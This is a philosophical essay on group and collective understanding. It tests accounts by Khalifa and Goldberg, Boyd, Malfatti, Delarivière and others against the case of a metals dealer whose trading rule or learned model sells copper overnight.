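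Loose talk is only roughly right, as when someone says at two minutes to three that it is three o'clock. Khalifa and Goldberg recommend using these sentences in this way, and do not claim that speakers already do. They also stop short of nihilism. They hold that we need not suppose that communities understand things, which leaves open whether some do.

Unlike the summative view, the proposal holds that one member's understanding can be enough for the group to understand, and that a majority's is not enough if they have kept it to themselves. Khalifa and Goldberg illustrate the first point with Copernicus, who in 1543 published his theory that the planets go round the sun. Most astronomers of the time rejected it, so on the summative view the astronomy community did not understand planetary orbits in 1543. On Khalifa and Goldberg's proposal, one can properly say that it did, because Copernicus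 understood them, had built on earlier astronomers' work and had published.

Khalifa and Goldberg know that it sounds odd to credit "the community" with Copernicus's understanding. They explain that a speaker who does this, when she could have named Copernicus, normally suggests that the understanding was available to the community's members generally. She can withdraw the suggestion by adding that few astronomers could appreciate it at the time, and they think the sentence is then fine. They also point out that people readily say that Copernicus advanced the community's understanding in 1543, which would be strange if the community had none.

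Many readers will still find the sentence about 1543 misleading, so the way people talk now gives the proposal only limited support. This does not refute the proposal, which is about how we ought to talk.

Khalifa and Goldberg mainly argue that the burden of proof falls on those who think that communities understand. An opponent may say that, by admitting so many social influences on understanding, they have in effect accepted group understanding. They reply by taking each influence and asking whether anyone would infer a group mind from it in other cases. If Charles knows the temperature of his living room from a thermometer made by a firm called Tempcorp, nobody concludes that Charles and Tempcorp collectively know it. Similarly, a scientist who believes what she reads in a colleague's article does not form a joint believer with him. Their opponents therefore have to identify something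 that group understanding requires and that an account of individuals under social influence leaves out.

This shifts the burden of proof fairly but does not settle the matter. A group might understand because of how these influences work together, even if none would be enough alone, and examining them one by one could miss that. Khalifa and Goldberg claim only that their account does at least as well as its rivals, and leave a detailed comparison for later work.

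### The dealer on Tuesday night and on Wednesday

Khalifa and Goldberg limit their thesis to whole scientific communities, such as neuroscience. They take no position on smaller scientific groups or on groups outside science, though they think their arguments might extend to them. Applying the thesis to a metals dealer therefore goes beyond what they defend. *Pritchard's reply to commentaries on 'Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge'* gives some encouragement for doing so. It reports an argument by Mirko Farina that, in closely integrated work such as software engineering, colleagues often extend what individuals know without creating knowledge that belongs to the group.

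Nobody at the dealer met condition (a) at 02:14, so it would be wrong to say, even loosely, that the dealer understood the sale. Among the astronomers of 1543, at least one person, Copernicus, had the relevant understanding.

By Wednesday morning this can change. Suppose that Ben tells Ada about the cancelled order and Chen tells her about the new limit. She works out why the program sold, checks that a faulty price feed was not to blame and files the incident report that the dealer's procedures require. She now understands the sale, thanks partly to her colleagues, and has communicated it properly. On this account the dealer has helped to produce Ada's understanding without possessing any of its own. If Ben and Chen have not yet read her report, the views give different verdicts:

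| Can we say that the dealer understands why the program sold? | Written rule, 02:14 | Written rule, after Ada's report | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative view, counting a majority | No | No, only one of three does | No |
| Kallestrup's version, carried over to understanding | No | Yes, if Ada has the authority | No |
| Khalifa and Goldberg's fictionalism, carried over to firms | No | Yes, as loose talk | No |

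The last column assumes that Ada can never find out why the model sold. She may still understand something about the model, for example that it tends to sell when prices fall. Khalifa and Goldberg's proposal covers lesser degrees of understanding, so we could then say that the dealer understands its model a little.

Condition (b) has an odd consequence for the secretive trading firms that Lange visited. The trader who waited until his colleagues had gone home before explaining his system may have understood it very well. But if the firm's norms forbade him to explain it to them, the firm could not count as understanding the system through him, even loosely.

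Software could give the dealer understanding on Tuesday night only if the software were part of the group. The philosopher Alexander Bird has argued that automated systems that collect data, analyse them and publish the results can add to scientific knowledge without any human taking part. Khalifa and Goldberg reply with the example of a thermometer that posts its readings on a laboratory's website. If nobody on the team looks at the readings, the team does not know the temperature and is only in a position to find out. Knight's 97 unread emails are much like those readings, as was the dealer's trading log until Ben opened it.

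They also argue that when such a system goes wrong, somebody has to answer for it, and the system cannot. They conclude that the system is an instrument and not part of a group that understands. This argument is awkward for them outside science, because firms, unlike scientific disciplines, can be fined. Knight agreed to pay the SEC $12 million. If being answerable for errors is a mark of something that can understand, firms have a better claim to understanding than thermometers or scientific disciplines do. A fictionalist would have to add that holding a firm to account is only a convenient way of dealing with the people in it.

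In an earlier paper, *Hybrid collective intentionality*, Brouwer, Ferrario and Porello (2020) give a more direct reason to doubt that software is mere surroundings. They argue that what a group believes and intends does not depend on its members' states of mind alone, and that non-human factors can play a part. They build on a tradition, going back to David Lewis, in which a thing's beliefs and aims are roughly those that make the best sense of what it does. A second metals dealer might have staff with exactly the same beliefs and intentions as Ada, Ben and Chen, but a program that, because of a fault, never received the new limit and still uses $300. At 02:14 the first dealer would sell and the second would not. Anyone who predicted what the two dealers would do from their employees' minds alone would be wrong about one of them.

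A fictionalist can accept all this, since a broken thermometer also changes what a laboratory does. The example may show that the first dealer had a policy of selling at a loss of $200 a tonne, and that the policy was partly in its software. But to show that the dealer understood the sale, one would also have to explain how it grasped the connection between the cancelled order, the new limit and the fall in price when none of its employees did.

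## Understanding that a group has and no member has

Boyd thinks this is also the main difficulty for his own position. In *Group Understanding* he defends a non-summative view, on which whether a group understands something does not depend only on whether its members do. He accepts that the two must still be linked in some way. A firm whose staff had never had anything to do with copper could hardly understand a sale of copper. He therefore has to say what the members must do or think for their group to understand something that none of them understands.

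Ben can know one reason for the sale and Chen another, but grasping the sale is harder to divide among several people. Whoever grasps it sees how all the reasons together bear on it and can use them to explain it.

### Four people on a rope

Boyd starts from the literal sense of "grasp". A man has fallen into a river, and a friend on the bank throws him a rope. The current is too strong for the friend, so three other people take hold. None of the four could keep a grip on the rope alone, but together they pull the man in and steer him round any obstacles. They grasp the rope as a group, and there is nothing mysterious about it. Boyd thinks a group can grasp an explanation in much the same way if its members depend on each other as the rescuers do.

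On his definition, a group grasps a fact *p* and its relation to the reasons for *p* just in case:

- (i) the group represents *p* and the reasons for it; and
- (ii) the members of the group are "mutually p-reliant".

Members are mutually *p*-reliant if they recognise that they are contributing to the goal of understanding *p* and that, in the circumstances, they could not reach it alone. Boyd deliberately leaves open how a group represents something, so condition (i) is compatible with different theories of group belief.

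The members have to rely on one another. Suppose the friend who threw the rope is a bodybuilder who could manage alone, and the others take hold only to look helpful. Then he has a grip on the rope, but the group does not. Similarly, Boyd says that when students leave a joint project to the one hard worker among them, that student understands the subject but the group does not.

When four people pull on a rope, their pulls add up without any of them having to think about it, but somebody has to put reasons together. Suppose two detectives each know half of the explanation for a theft, know that they need each other to solve the case, and have arranged to meet tomorrow. Taken literally, Boyd's definition implies that they already grasp, as a group, why the theft happened, even though nobody could explain it today. The definition seems to need a further condition, that the members have put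 their reasons together or can do so promptly when asked.

### Two car repair shops

In Boyd's main example, the members do bring their reasons together. Dependable Autobody employs specialists in engines, brakes, wheels and so on. They work on each car in a fixed order, and each specialist trusts that the others have done their part. The shop fixes most cars quickly. Dysfunctional Autobody has equally good specialists who do not get along. They look at cars in no particular order and keep rechecking each other's work. They usually fix the cars too, but take much longer.

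Boyd holds that the staff of Dependable Autobody, as a group, understand how to fix cars, and that the staff of Dysfunctional Autobody, as a group, lack much of this understanding. He imagines a car that makes an odd noise because of a combination of faults in the brakes and the alignment. Both shops would fix the noise. The specialists at Dependable Autobody talk to each other, so they could discover the cause, explain it to the owner and warn that something similar might happen again. At Dysfunctional Autobody, one mechanic would fix the brakes and another the alignment, and nobody could tell the owner what had been wrong.

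The example is useful for thinking about trading firms because both shops get results, and a firm may likewise make money from its trades for years without understanding them. But the example makes trust look better than it is. People who rely on each other can easily share a mistake, and some of the rechecking at Dysfunctional Autobody would have helped Knight Capital. Dependable Autobody's real advantage over its competitor is that its mechanics talk to each other.

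In a large organisation, most people do not know what most of the others do. Boyd's example is a big laboratory trying to find out how a virus replicates, where many researchers deal only with their own team. To include such cases, he widens the definition so that members also count as mutually reliant if they belong to a mutually reliant subgroup that is itself mutually reliant with the other subgroups. A researcher then relies on her team and her team relies on other teams, provided that all are ultimately trying to figure out the same thing.

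### Producing understanding and having it

One could grant everything Boyd says about the good repair shop and still deny that the group understands anything. Suppose someone who wants to understand a complex scientific fact asks several experts, and each explains the part in their own field. The experts have together produced understanding, but the person who asked has it. Perhaps the mechanics also produce understanding without having it as a group. Khalifa and Goldberg think of scientific communities in roughly this way.

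Boyd has three replies. First, no individual at Dependable Autobody understands how to fix a whole car. If the mechanics' work produces this understanding, somebody or something must have it, and only the group is left. Second, the group can do what no member can. The brake specialist can deal with all sorts of brakes but not a steering problem, while the group can deal with both. Third, customers treat the shop as the expert on their cars and would not treat any single mechanic as one, but the person who consulted the scientists might well count as an expert afterwards.

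The reply that something must have the understanding assumes that an understanding of the whole car exists. An opponent can say that the shop produces only repaired cars and several people's understanding of parts of cars. The point about experts is not decisive either, because people also defer to reference books. Boyd's best reply is the one about abilities, since grasping something is largely a matter of being able to do things with it.

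But if the brake specialist has talked to her colleague and explains how the two faults combined when the owner asks about the noise, she understands the noise herself. If nobody at the shop has worked out how the faults combined, each specialist can explain only one of them to the owner. The owner then puts the two explanations together, just like the person who consulted the scientists.

Hauswald (2019), in *Kollektives Verstehen*, describes a case of the second kind that is more favourable to the group. Three scientists from different fields all accept the same correct theory of a very complex phenomenon. When a visitor asks them to explain it, each in turn explains the part that belongs to their own field. At least one of them has a rough overview that is sufficient to coordinate the explanation. By the end the visitor understands the phenomenon, but none of the scientists does, because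 none could follow the other two.

Hauswald does not decide whether the three scientists understand the phenomenon as a group. It is somewhat counterintuitive to say that they do, but denying it is also problematic, because between them they can explain the phenomenon and say what would happen if things were different. Philosophers usually take such abilities, together with acceptance of a correct theory, to be enough for understanding. The case gives Boyd's view some support, but only for groups that can deliver an explanation when asked, and such a group seems to need a coordinator.

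### Joint commitment

Another approach to group understanding starts from the official positions that groups adopt. In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert proposed that a group believes something when its members jointly accept it, whether or not most of them believe it. Gilbert and Pilchman illustrate this in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups* with a conversation about the weather. To be pleasant, Joe tells Karen that it is a lovely day, and she politely agrees. When they meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be correctly reporting what they think as a pair, even if neither privately thinks so.

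In Gilbert's later wording, people collectively believe something if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it "as a body". They have bound themselves to act together, as far as they can, like a single believer. Someone who decides on her own to go to the shops can change her mind, but Joe cannot drop the view about the weather so easily. If he now tells Fred that the day is miserable, Karen is in a position to rebuke him.

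Hauswald applies this to understanding. For example, after a political party loses an election, its leaders agree on an explanation of why voters left, and the party chairman announces, "We have understood." For this to be true, the explanation must be correct and the leaders must be able to use it. If the chairman could not answer journalists' questions about it, it would be wrong to say that the leadership understood. But the leaders need not personally believe the explanation.

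### Malfatti's panel and her teachers

Malfatti (2022) argues in *Understanding phenomena* that to understand something is to reasonably endorse an adequate and intelligible "epistemic mediator" that accounts for it. A mediator can be a theory, a model or even an object, such as a map or a mechanical model of the solar system. It accounts for something by helping people deal with it, which does not always require reasons. A good city map helps a visitor reach the station without explaining why the road there twists.

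A mediator is adequate if a suitably prepared person can get accurate information from it, even if it is not strictly true. The ideal gas model, for example, treats molecules as infinitely small. A mediator is intelligible to people who can read it and use it to draw conclusions and answer questions about what would happen if things were different. This ability is close to what Boyd means by grasping.

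Malfatti distinguishes endorsing a theory from accepting it. People can accept anything for a practical purpose. Someone might accept astrology for an evening to entertain her dinner guests. Endorsing a theory means regarding it as good enough for finding out what the world is like, so a person who endorses one has to take notice of evidence. The endorsement is reasonable if the theory is better than the available alternatives and fits with what the person already thinks.

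To refute the summative view, Malfatti needs a group that meets these conditions although no member does. She first considers a panel of experts who have to recommend a treatment for COVID-19. The available theories of the disease lead to incompatible treatments. The experts cannot agree on the best theory but have to act quickly, so they adopt the one that everybody ranked second, which turns out to be right. No expert endorses this theory, so none understands the disease, but the panel is committed to it.

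Malfatti objects that the panel in this case seems to have accepted the theory to reach a decision, without endorsing it. Malfatti also thinks the panel was lucky, since a different voting procedure could easily have produced a worse theory.

Her second case does not depend on luck. A headteacher asks a school's science teachers to run a desk where pupils can ask about climate change. All of them privately deny that human activity is warming the planet. They nevertheless form a research group, read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and come to understand the theory of human-caused warming very well. They agree that as a group they should follow the scientific community, partly because the headteacher expects it and partly because they want their pupils to trust science. At the desk, any of them can explain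 what difference it makes if a pupil cycles to school.

According to Malfatti, no teacher in the group understands why the planet is warming, because each only accepts the theory, and does so only while teaching. She thinks the group does understand it, because the group has no sceptical opinions that could conflict with the theory, and its commitment lasts as long as the group and the evidence do. The group also did not pick the right theory by luck, since it follows the scientific community, which is generally reliable.

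### Whether the teachers' group endorses the theory

This argument works only if the group endorses the theory and does not just speak as if it did. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's objection to views like Gilbert's makes this doubtful. Oxford University Press' *Group belief* presents the objection with a slightly fictionalised example about the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes cancer. For financial reasons, they openly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither addictive nor harmful, and the company advertises accordingly. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and so would not be lying. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Epistemology of Groups*, a review of Lackey's book, calls the objection compelling.

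Malfatti answers the tobacco case by arguing that endorsement, in her sense, always responds to evidence, while she thinks joint commitment in Gilbert's sense need not. The directors ignored the evidence, so their company did not endorse what it advertised. The teachers' group, by contrast, would change its position if climate scientists changed theirs.

However, a single person can follow the evidence this closely without endorsing anything. A museum guide might privately doubt climate change but rewrite her talk whenever the IPCC publishes a new report. By Malfatti's own standard, she merely accepts the theory. The teachers' group looks like several such guides who have agreed to keep their own opinions out of the group's. That agreement is the only reason the group has no conflicting opinions. A printed leaflet would have no conflicting opinions either, and its text would not change. Unlike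 a leaflet, the group can answer new questions, but an individual teacher works out each answer. The group seems to present the theory rather than endorse it.

Malfatti could reply that endorsement is different in groups. Gilbert and Pilchman warn against assuming that distinctions philosophers have drawn for individuals, including the one between belief and acceptance, also apply to groups. Endorsement by a group might then be only a stable commitment that follows the evidence. But Malfatti's argument against the summative view applies the same definition of understanding to the group and to its members. If "endorse" means something easier for groups, it is unsurprising that the group meets the definition and the teachers do not.

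### What Boyd's account would need to cover the dealer

At 02:14 the dealer's three employees know, between them, about the rule, the cancelled order and the new limit, but none of them knows about the fall in price or the sale. The dealer therefore meets Boyd's condition (i) only if its computer records count as its representations. Boyd's definition allows this but gives no reason to believe it.

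Condition (ii) is a bigger problem. Ada, Ben and Chen know that they need each other to run the copper business, but their shared aim is to sell copper at a profit, not to understand each sale. Boyd's definition refers to the aim of understanding, although his mechanics mainly aim to fix cars. The difference hardly matters in a repair shop, because mechanics usually have to find out what is wrong with a car before they can fix it. But it matters a lot in automated trading, because a firm buys such a system partly to sell without anybody working out the reasons for each sale.

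The high-frequency trading firms Lange visited are even further from meeting the condition. A developer there knows he is contributing to something he could not build alone. But he is not supposed to find out how the parts fit together, so he can hardly see himself as helping his colleagues understand the whole. Boyd's extension to subgroups does not help, because the teams would also have to share the aim of understanding.

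On Wednesday morning, Ada asks Ben and Chen to help her find out why the program sold. All three have this aim and need each other to achieve it. But Ada's rule is so short that she will soon understand the sale by herself, and then a fictionalist can describe the case as well as Boyd's account does. Boyd's account would make a difference at a bigger firm, where the full explanation was too much for any one person but the staff could give it jointly, as Hauswald's three scientists do.

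If the dealer uses the learned model, the employees cannot give the explanation even together. Only the software could supply what is missing, and it would have to be a member of the group to do so. Ordinary software fails condition (ii) because it recognises no aims and does not know that it needs anyone. Ada depends on the program, but the dependence is not mutual in Boyd's sense.

Boyd could drop the requirement that members recognise a shared aim, as Delarivière (2020) does in *Collective Understanding*. He holds that understanding something means having enough of the abilities appropriate to it, and that a group can have these through a division of labour, without any joint intention or commitment. This account would suit a trading firm much better. At 02:14 someone could have telephoned Ada, Ben and Chen, who would probably have explained the sale within an hour. People keep their abilities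 while they sleep, so one might conclude that the dealer understood the sale all along.

A mathematician who understands a proof still understands it while asleep because she has already put its steps together. The dealer's employees had not yet done this for the sale, so at 02:14 the dealer could have come to understand it but did not yet do so. With the learned model, even the telephone calls would not have produced an understanding of the sale.

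### What Malfatti's account would need

The table compares the teachers, whose mediator is the theory of climate change, with a dealer whose mediator is the learned model it uses.

| Malfatti's condition | Each teacher | The teachers' group, according to Malfatti | The dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the mediator | No, only accepts it | Yes | Arguably, since it stakes its money on the model |
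| Does so reasonably | Does not arise | Yes | Perhaps, if Ada tested the model well |
| The mediator is adequate | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, if someone can get accurate information from it about why it sells |
| The mediator is intelligible | Yes | Yes, to every member | No, not to anyone |

The teachers can work with their theory but have the wrong attitude to it. At the dealer, Ada, Ben and Chen may be entirely willing to endorse the model, but they cannot follow it. So even if Malfatti is right that a group can endorse something its members do not, that does not solve the dealer's problem.

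Malfatti concedes in a note that her group finds the theory intelligible only because every teacher does. She offers two replies. The first is to change the example so that the group can do things with the theory that no teacher can do alone, and she cites Boyd here. The second is to say that a group already has a kind of collective understanding if it meets just one of the conditions collectively. The second reply does not help the dealer, because the model would still have to be intelligible to someone. The first makes her account depend on Boyd's, which cannot cover the learned model either unless the software is a member of the group.

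The dealer might do better with a simpler mediator. Ada could study the model's past sales and write a one-page summary saying, for instance, that it tends to sell when prices fall quickly and there is a lot of unreserved copper. Malfatti allows simplified mediators, so the summary could give the dealer some understanding of how the model generally behaves. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* cites a similar argument by Sullivan, that people can understand a phenomenon without knowing every detail of a model's computation. This is plausible if the phenomenon is the copper market, but the details Ada left out may be the ones that explain why the model sold at 02:14 and not half an hour earlier. Ada would also understand as much from her summary as the dealer did, so this would not be a case of a group understanding something that no member understands.

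## What it means for understanding to move up a level

With her one-page summary of the learned model, Ada has in one sense moved up a level. People who claim that understanding "moves up" as systems grow more complex may mean only that somebody understands a coarser description of what the system does. They may also mean that people understand the checks that would catch a mistaken sale, or that the firm itself understands what its clerks no longer understand. Brunnermeier's remark that society understands more than any of its members is compatible with all three meanings, but only the third requires a group that understands.

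### Coarser descriptions and better checks

The owner of the metals dealer could understand the policy of selling unreserved copper once the loss passes a limit without having heard of the 400 tonnes. For many purposes the policy is more useful to understand than the sale, since the owner can change it but cannot take back the sale. But someone who understands only the policy cannot tell whether a particular sale followed it. Knight Capital's managers presumably understood what their router was for, but that did not help them on the morning when it failed to work as intended.

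Checks can catch a system that departs from its policy. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, describe how navigation teams on large navy ships catch mistakes. When a ship enters or leaves port, observers read bearings through telescopic sights, and a plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. Two lines would fix the ship's position, but the procedure always uses three. The lines form a small triangle, which gets bigger if one bearing is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins recorded a surprising number of errors, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of them. Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who watched the others work and did none of the calculations.

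To catch an error, a person needs access to some sign of it, an idea of what the result should be, and enough attention to see that the two don't match. The Commonwealth Bank had both sets of reports in its own files but lacked the attention to notice the difference.

The navigators had another advantage over a firm with a learned model. Novices took bearings before they moved on to plotting, so a plotter who noticed a bad bearing could guess from experience what had gone wrong. Nobody at the dealer has done the learned model's job, so Chen might see immediately that the model had sold at an absurd price but have no idea why.

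The owner can understand the policy, and Chen can understand the checks, without the dealer understanding anything. Fictionalists and supporters of the summative view can therefore accept that understanding often moves up in these ways, but they deny that the dealer itself understands the sale.

### An argument that the firm understands

The argument for that claim has four premises:

1. To understand something is to have enough of the abilities appropriate to it.
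2. The firm has enough of the abilities appropriate to its sales.
3. No member of the firm has these abilities, and neither do the members merely added together.
4. Treating the firm as a single agent is the best way to explain what it does.

If all four are true, the firm understands its sales even though its members do not. This argument draws mostly on Delarivière's work, though he leaves open whether any existing group meets the conditions.

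He defends premise 1 against the view that understanding is a state of mind and that abilities are only its outward signs. He points out that nobody can look into another person's mind, so on that view we have no idea whether Euclid understood geometry. And if we met somebody who was extremely good at geometry but had unexpected things going on in their mind, we would revise our ideas about what goes on in the minds of people who understand geometry, rather than conclude that this person did not understand it.

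Delarivière argues that understanding requires a wide range of abilities, in reply to the objection that a pupil can give the right answer without understanding it. A pupil who has memorised an answer has only one of these abilities. She cannot put the answer in different words, apply it to a practical problem or say what would follow if things had been different. He thinks it is hard to say what somebody with the whole range would still be missing.

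This is a good reply to the objection about the pupil, but the argument about Euclid is weaker. It shows that we judge understanding by abilities, not that understanding consists of them. People judged temperature by the height of a column of mercury long before they knew what temperature was, and temperature turned out to be something other than that height. Philosophers who think that understanding requires consciousness will reject premise 1 for this sort of reason.

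### What the dealer can do

Hills's six abilities offer a way to test premise 2. In the table, the software counts as part of the dealer, and the staff have until Wednesday morning to talk to each other.

| Ability | Dealer with Ada's rule | Dealer with the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of the sale | Yes, through Chen | Nobody has an explanation to offer |
| Explain the sale in one's own words | Yes, through Ada | No |
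| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Yes, through Ada or the program | Only in that the model turns the figures into a sale |
| Draw a similar conclusion from similar reasons | Yes, through Ada or the program | Only by running the model on other figures |
| Given the sale, supply the right explanation | Yes, through Ada | No |
| Given a similar sale, supply its explanation | Yes, through Ada | No |

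The dealer with Ada's rule does well, but Ada's name appears in almost every row. By the time the dealer has all these abilities, Ada has them too, so premise 3 is false. Premise 3 is true at 02:14, when she does not yet know about the cancelled order or the new limit. But at that hour only the program is at work, and it can only turn figures into sales. At a firm this small, premises 2 and 3 are never both clearly true at the same time. A group like Hauswald's three scientists would avoid the problem.

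Ada can rerun the learned model with a loss of $190 a tonne instead of $210 and see whether it still sells. She can do this for any figures she likes, which puts her well ahead of the pupil with a memorised answer. Philosophers whom Delarivière cites regard answering such what-if questions as central to understanding.

Turning the answers into an explanation is harder. If the model takes in 300 quantities, Ada needs 300 runs to change each of them once, 44,850 to change every pair and about 4.5 million to change every set of three. A computer could do the runs, but somebody would still have to find a pattern in the results. If there is a simple pattern, Ada may find it and understand the sale, but otherwise she has only a very long list of answers.

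Delarivière thinks that how many abilities are enough depends on the aims of the people asking. A dealer that only wants to make money may be satisfied if the model sells at good prices, but an auditor who has to decide whether the 02:14 sale was a mistake needs the explanation.

### Classes, planets and group agents

Even if the abilities are there, we still have to say whether they belong to the firm or to the people in it. Delarivière adapts an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that something is an agent if we can predict a great deal of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dennett sees no further question of whether it really has them. Delarivière applies this test to a group's beliefs, its aim of finding things out and its methods for doing so. A group that passes is a group agent, and any understanding it shows can be its own.

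He explains what passing would involve with three imaginary groups that sit the same carefully designed exam.

In the Composite Class, arbitrarily chosen people, some of them experts, take turns adding their own answers to a single exam paper. Some of the answers are excellent, but the paper is a jumble. Imagining a single candidate would not help someone predict the next answer, but finding out whose turn it was would.

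In the Summative Class, the members write down only what all or most of them agree on. The paper now reads as if one person had written it, so imagining a single candidate works quite well, but no better than asking what most of the members think. "The class believes" is therefore just a shorter way of saying that most of its members believe something.

In the Expert Planet thought experiment, each inhabitant plays the part of one neuron, so that the whole planet works exactly like an expert's brain and body. The scenario is related to Ned Block's nation of people acting as neurons. The planet fills in a vast exam paper. Its inhabitants may have opinions about the questions, but these do not directly affect the answers, because each inhabitant contributes only as a neuron. Predicting the answers therefore requires considering what the planet believes.

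The Composite Class lacks a higher-level pattern, which is a regularity in what the group does that people can use without knowing what each member is doing. The Summative Class has such a pattern but lacks what Delarivière calls emergence. A group's property is emergent if there is no straightforward way to map it onto properties of the members. He compares describing a person's beliefs neuron by neuron to retelling a film's plot pixel by pixel. Emergent properties in this sense still depend entirely on the members, just as the pixels determine everything that appears on the screen.

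Emergence also comes in degrees. If a two-member group always gives the average of its members' answers, and one member thinks 3 + 2 is 4 while the other thinks it is 6, the group says 5. Neither member believes this, but the group's answer maps onto theirs so simply that Delarivière sees no need to bring in a group agent. He thinks Gilbert's joint commitments are also fairly easy to map onto members. The mapping gets harder as the procedure for combining contributions gets more complicated, and is hardest when members continually influence each other.

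Ada's rule gives the dealer's behaviour a higher-level pattern. A trader at the other firm could predict much of that behaviour by supposing that the dealer wants to avoid large losses and believes prices are falling. But the mapping from this description to individual people's contributions is short, since the rule comes from Ada, the stock figure from Ben and the limit from Chen. By Delarivière's standard, talk of what the dealer believes is therefore a convenient abbreviation.

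Replacing the rule with the learned model doesn't seem to make the dealer a better candidate for a group agent. Nobody can then map the dealer's sales onto what its staff believe, which counts in favour of group agency. But the sales map easily onto the model, because the dealer sells whenever the model's output is "sell". Delarivière's example of the simplest mapping is a group with only one operative member, whose view counts as the group's. The dealer looks like such a group, with software in the member's place. If there is an agent here besides Ada, Ben and Chen, it seems to be the model and not the firm. A bank where dozens of models and departments continually responded to each other would be a better candidate for a group agent.

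### Rupert's objection

The philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that any of this gives us a reason to believe in group minds. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, he considers how Microsoft comes to hire an imaginary employee called Sally. The members of a committee vote to offer her the job, somebody sends the letter, and money later arrives in her account. Rupert argues that once we know what all these people thought and did, we learn nothing more about the causes by adding that Microsoft intended to hire her. The sentence "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" may still be true without Microsoft having a mind, just as it is roughly true that the average American family has 3.14 members even though no actual family does.

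One could object that Sally's neurons explain everything she does, so by the same reasoning she has no beliefs either. Rupert replies that the cases differ. Neuroscience does not explain behaviour by beliefs, and psychology captures patterns that are awkward to describe in neuroscientific terms. But a company's employees already have beliefs, so explaining Microsoft's behaviour by what its employees believe is already psychology, and there is no need to suppose that Microsoft has beliefs too.

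Even an impressive group pattern may not require a group mind. If one feeding site has 80 per cent of the food and another has 20 per cent, about 80 per cent of the animals in the area will often go to the first, as if the population had solved a problem. A single great tit also divides its visits between sites roughly in proportion to the food at each. Rupert observes that if a hundred great tits are released, the group's pattern therefore follows by simple addition.

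Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, deny that explanations in terms of individuals are simpler than explanations in terms of groups. They consider three measures of simplicity. If we count kinds of things, a group explanation adds nothing, because it attributes the same kinds of states to the company as to its employees, such as beliefs and intentions. If we count the states themselves, it still adds nothing, because individuals already have an unlimited number. Somebody who believes her house has six rooms also believes that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight and so on. If we measure length, the group explanation may well be shorter. "Microsoft retrieved it from memory" can replace a long account of an employee who finds a file, reads it and tells her colleagues.

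The argument about numbers proves too much, since it would equally let us credit a filing cabinet with beliefs. The point about length is better, and it is close to Delarivière's own answer to Rupert. Delarivière in effect concedes that Rupert is right about the Summative Class, because it is just as easy to talk about the members as about the class. This is harder for the Expert Planet, because a complete explanation in terms of its inhabitants would mostly describe billions of people responding to signals, and nobody could use it to predict an exam answer.

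The disagreement is partly about what explanations are for. Rupert wants to know which states play a causal role, while Delarivière wants an explanation people can use. The dealer's case with Ada's rule doesn't require choosing between these aims, because a few sentences describing three employees and a short program give an explanation that is both complete and easy to use.

Automation does raise a problem for another of Rupert's arguments. He suggests that companies perform no intentional actions of their own because they act only through people. When Microsoft sends Sally a letter, for example, a person sends it. He allows that an automated factory might be an exception, and the 02:14 sale looks like one too, since nobody at the dealer did anything at that hour. Rupert could still explain the sale by citing what the staff did earlier and treating the program as a piece of equipment. This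 explanation works well for Ada's rule. With the learned model, Ada's intentions in choosing the training data explain why the dealer has a model that sells copper, but not why it sold at 02:14. The rest of the explanation is in the software, which is neither an individual in Rupert's sense nor the firm.

### Navigation as a group's thinking

The examples so far of groups with abilities of their own have been imaginary, but research on distributed cognition, in which people and instruments share a mental task, offers real ones. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treats the navigation team of a US Navy ship, which he calls by the pseudonym USS Palau, as a single thinking and computing system. He follows information as it passes between people, instruments and charts, and argues that groups must have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from those of their members. These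 properties do not always help. In his computer simulations, more communication did not always make a group better at its task, which is a reason for caution about Boyd's talkative mechanics.

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes how a large ship lost an important piece of navigational equipment while entering a harbour. Its team tried various arrangements, rather chaotically, before settling into a new and stable division of labour. In retrospect, it was the sort of arrangement one would hope a designer would produce, but nobody had designed all of it. Each team member had adapted to what seemed to be the demands of their own task, and some of the new division of labour came about without anyone reflecting on it. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

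This is good evidence for part of premise 3, because the team could do something that no member had worked out how to do. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because until somebody noticed the team's way of working, nobody on the bridge could have explained why it worked or said when it would fail. A dealer whose software has settled on profitable times to sell is in much the same position.

Philosophers often draw a stronger conclusion from the Palau. Hiller and Randall, in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, write that the crew as a whole knows the ship's location although no individual member does. This is hard to reconcile with Seifert and Hutchins's report that the plotter's job in such teams is to combine the bearings into a position. Once he has done so, he presumably knows where the ship is, though in a busy harbour he may be unable to work it out without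 the others.

### Knowledge without a knower among the members

Alexander Bird makes a bolder claim, that a community can know something no member knows. *Are Philosophers Functionally Integrated Enough to Socially Know?* (Pharr, 2025) summarises Bird's conditions. The members must divide the work and depend heavily on each other. The group must produce claims, have reasonably reliable ways of filtering out false ones, and be able to use the results in what it does or investigates next. Bird's example is the community of semiconductor physicists, who publish their results in journals, check them by peer review and use them to design computer chips. On his view, such a community can still know something it published long ago even if everyone who read the article has died.

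Jennifer Lackey objects with a case about the Chicago police. One officer knows that a boy is missing, a second knows what he was wearing, and a third has seen a boy in those clothes walking with a man in a park. Nobody puts the facts together, and it seems wrong to say that the police know where the boy probably is. Hiller and Randall agree, but change the case so that all officers send their reports to a program that combines them and prints the result. They hold that the police then know, even before anyone reads the print-out. If the program breaks down without anyone noticing, the police do not know, although every officer's state of mind is the same. On their view, the group's knowledge depends on whether it has a working structure designed to gather this kind of information.

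By this standard, Knight fairly clearly did not know what its unread emails reported, because nobody had designed them as alerts. The metals dealer probably did know at 02:14 that it had sold 400 tonnes, because it has a working system for recording its sales and updating its stock. Khalifa and Goldberg would disagree, as they do about the thermometer that posts its readings on a website.

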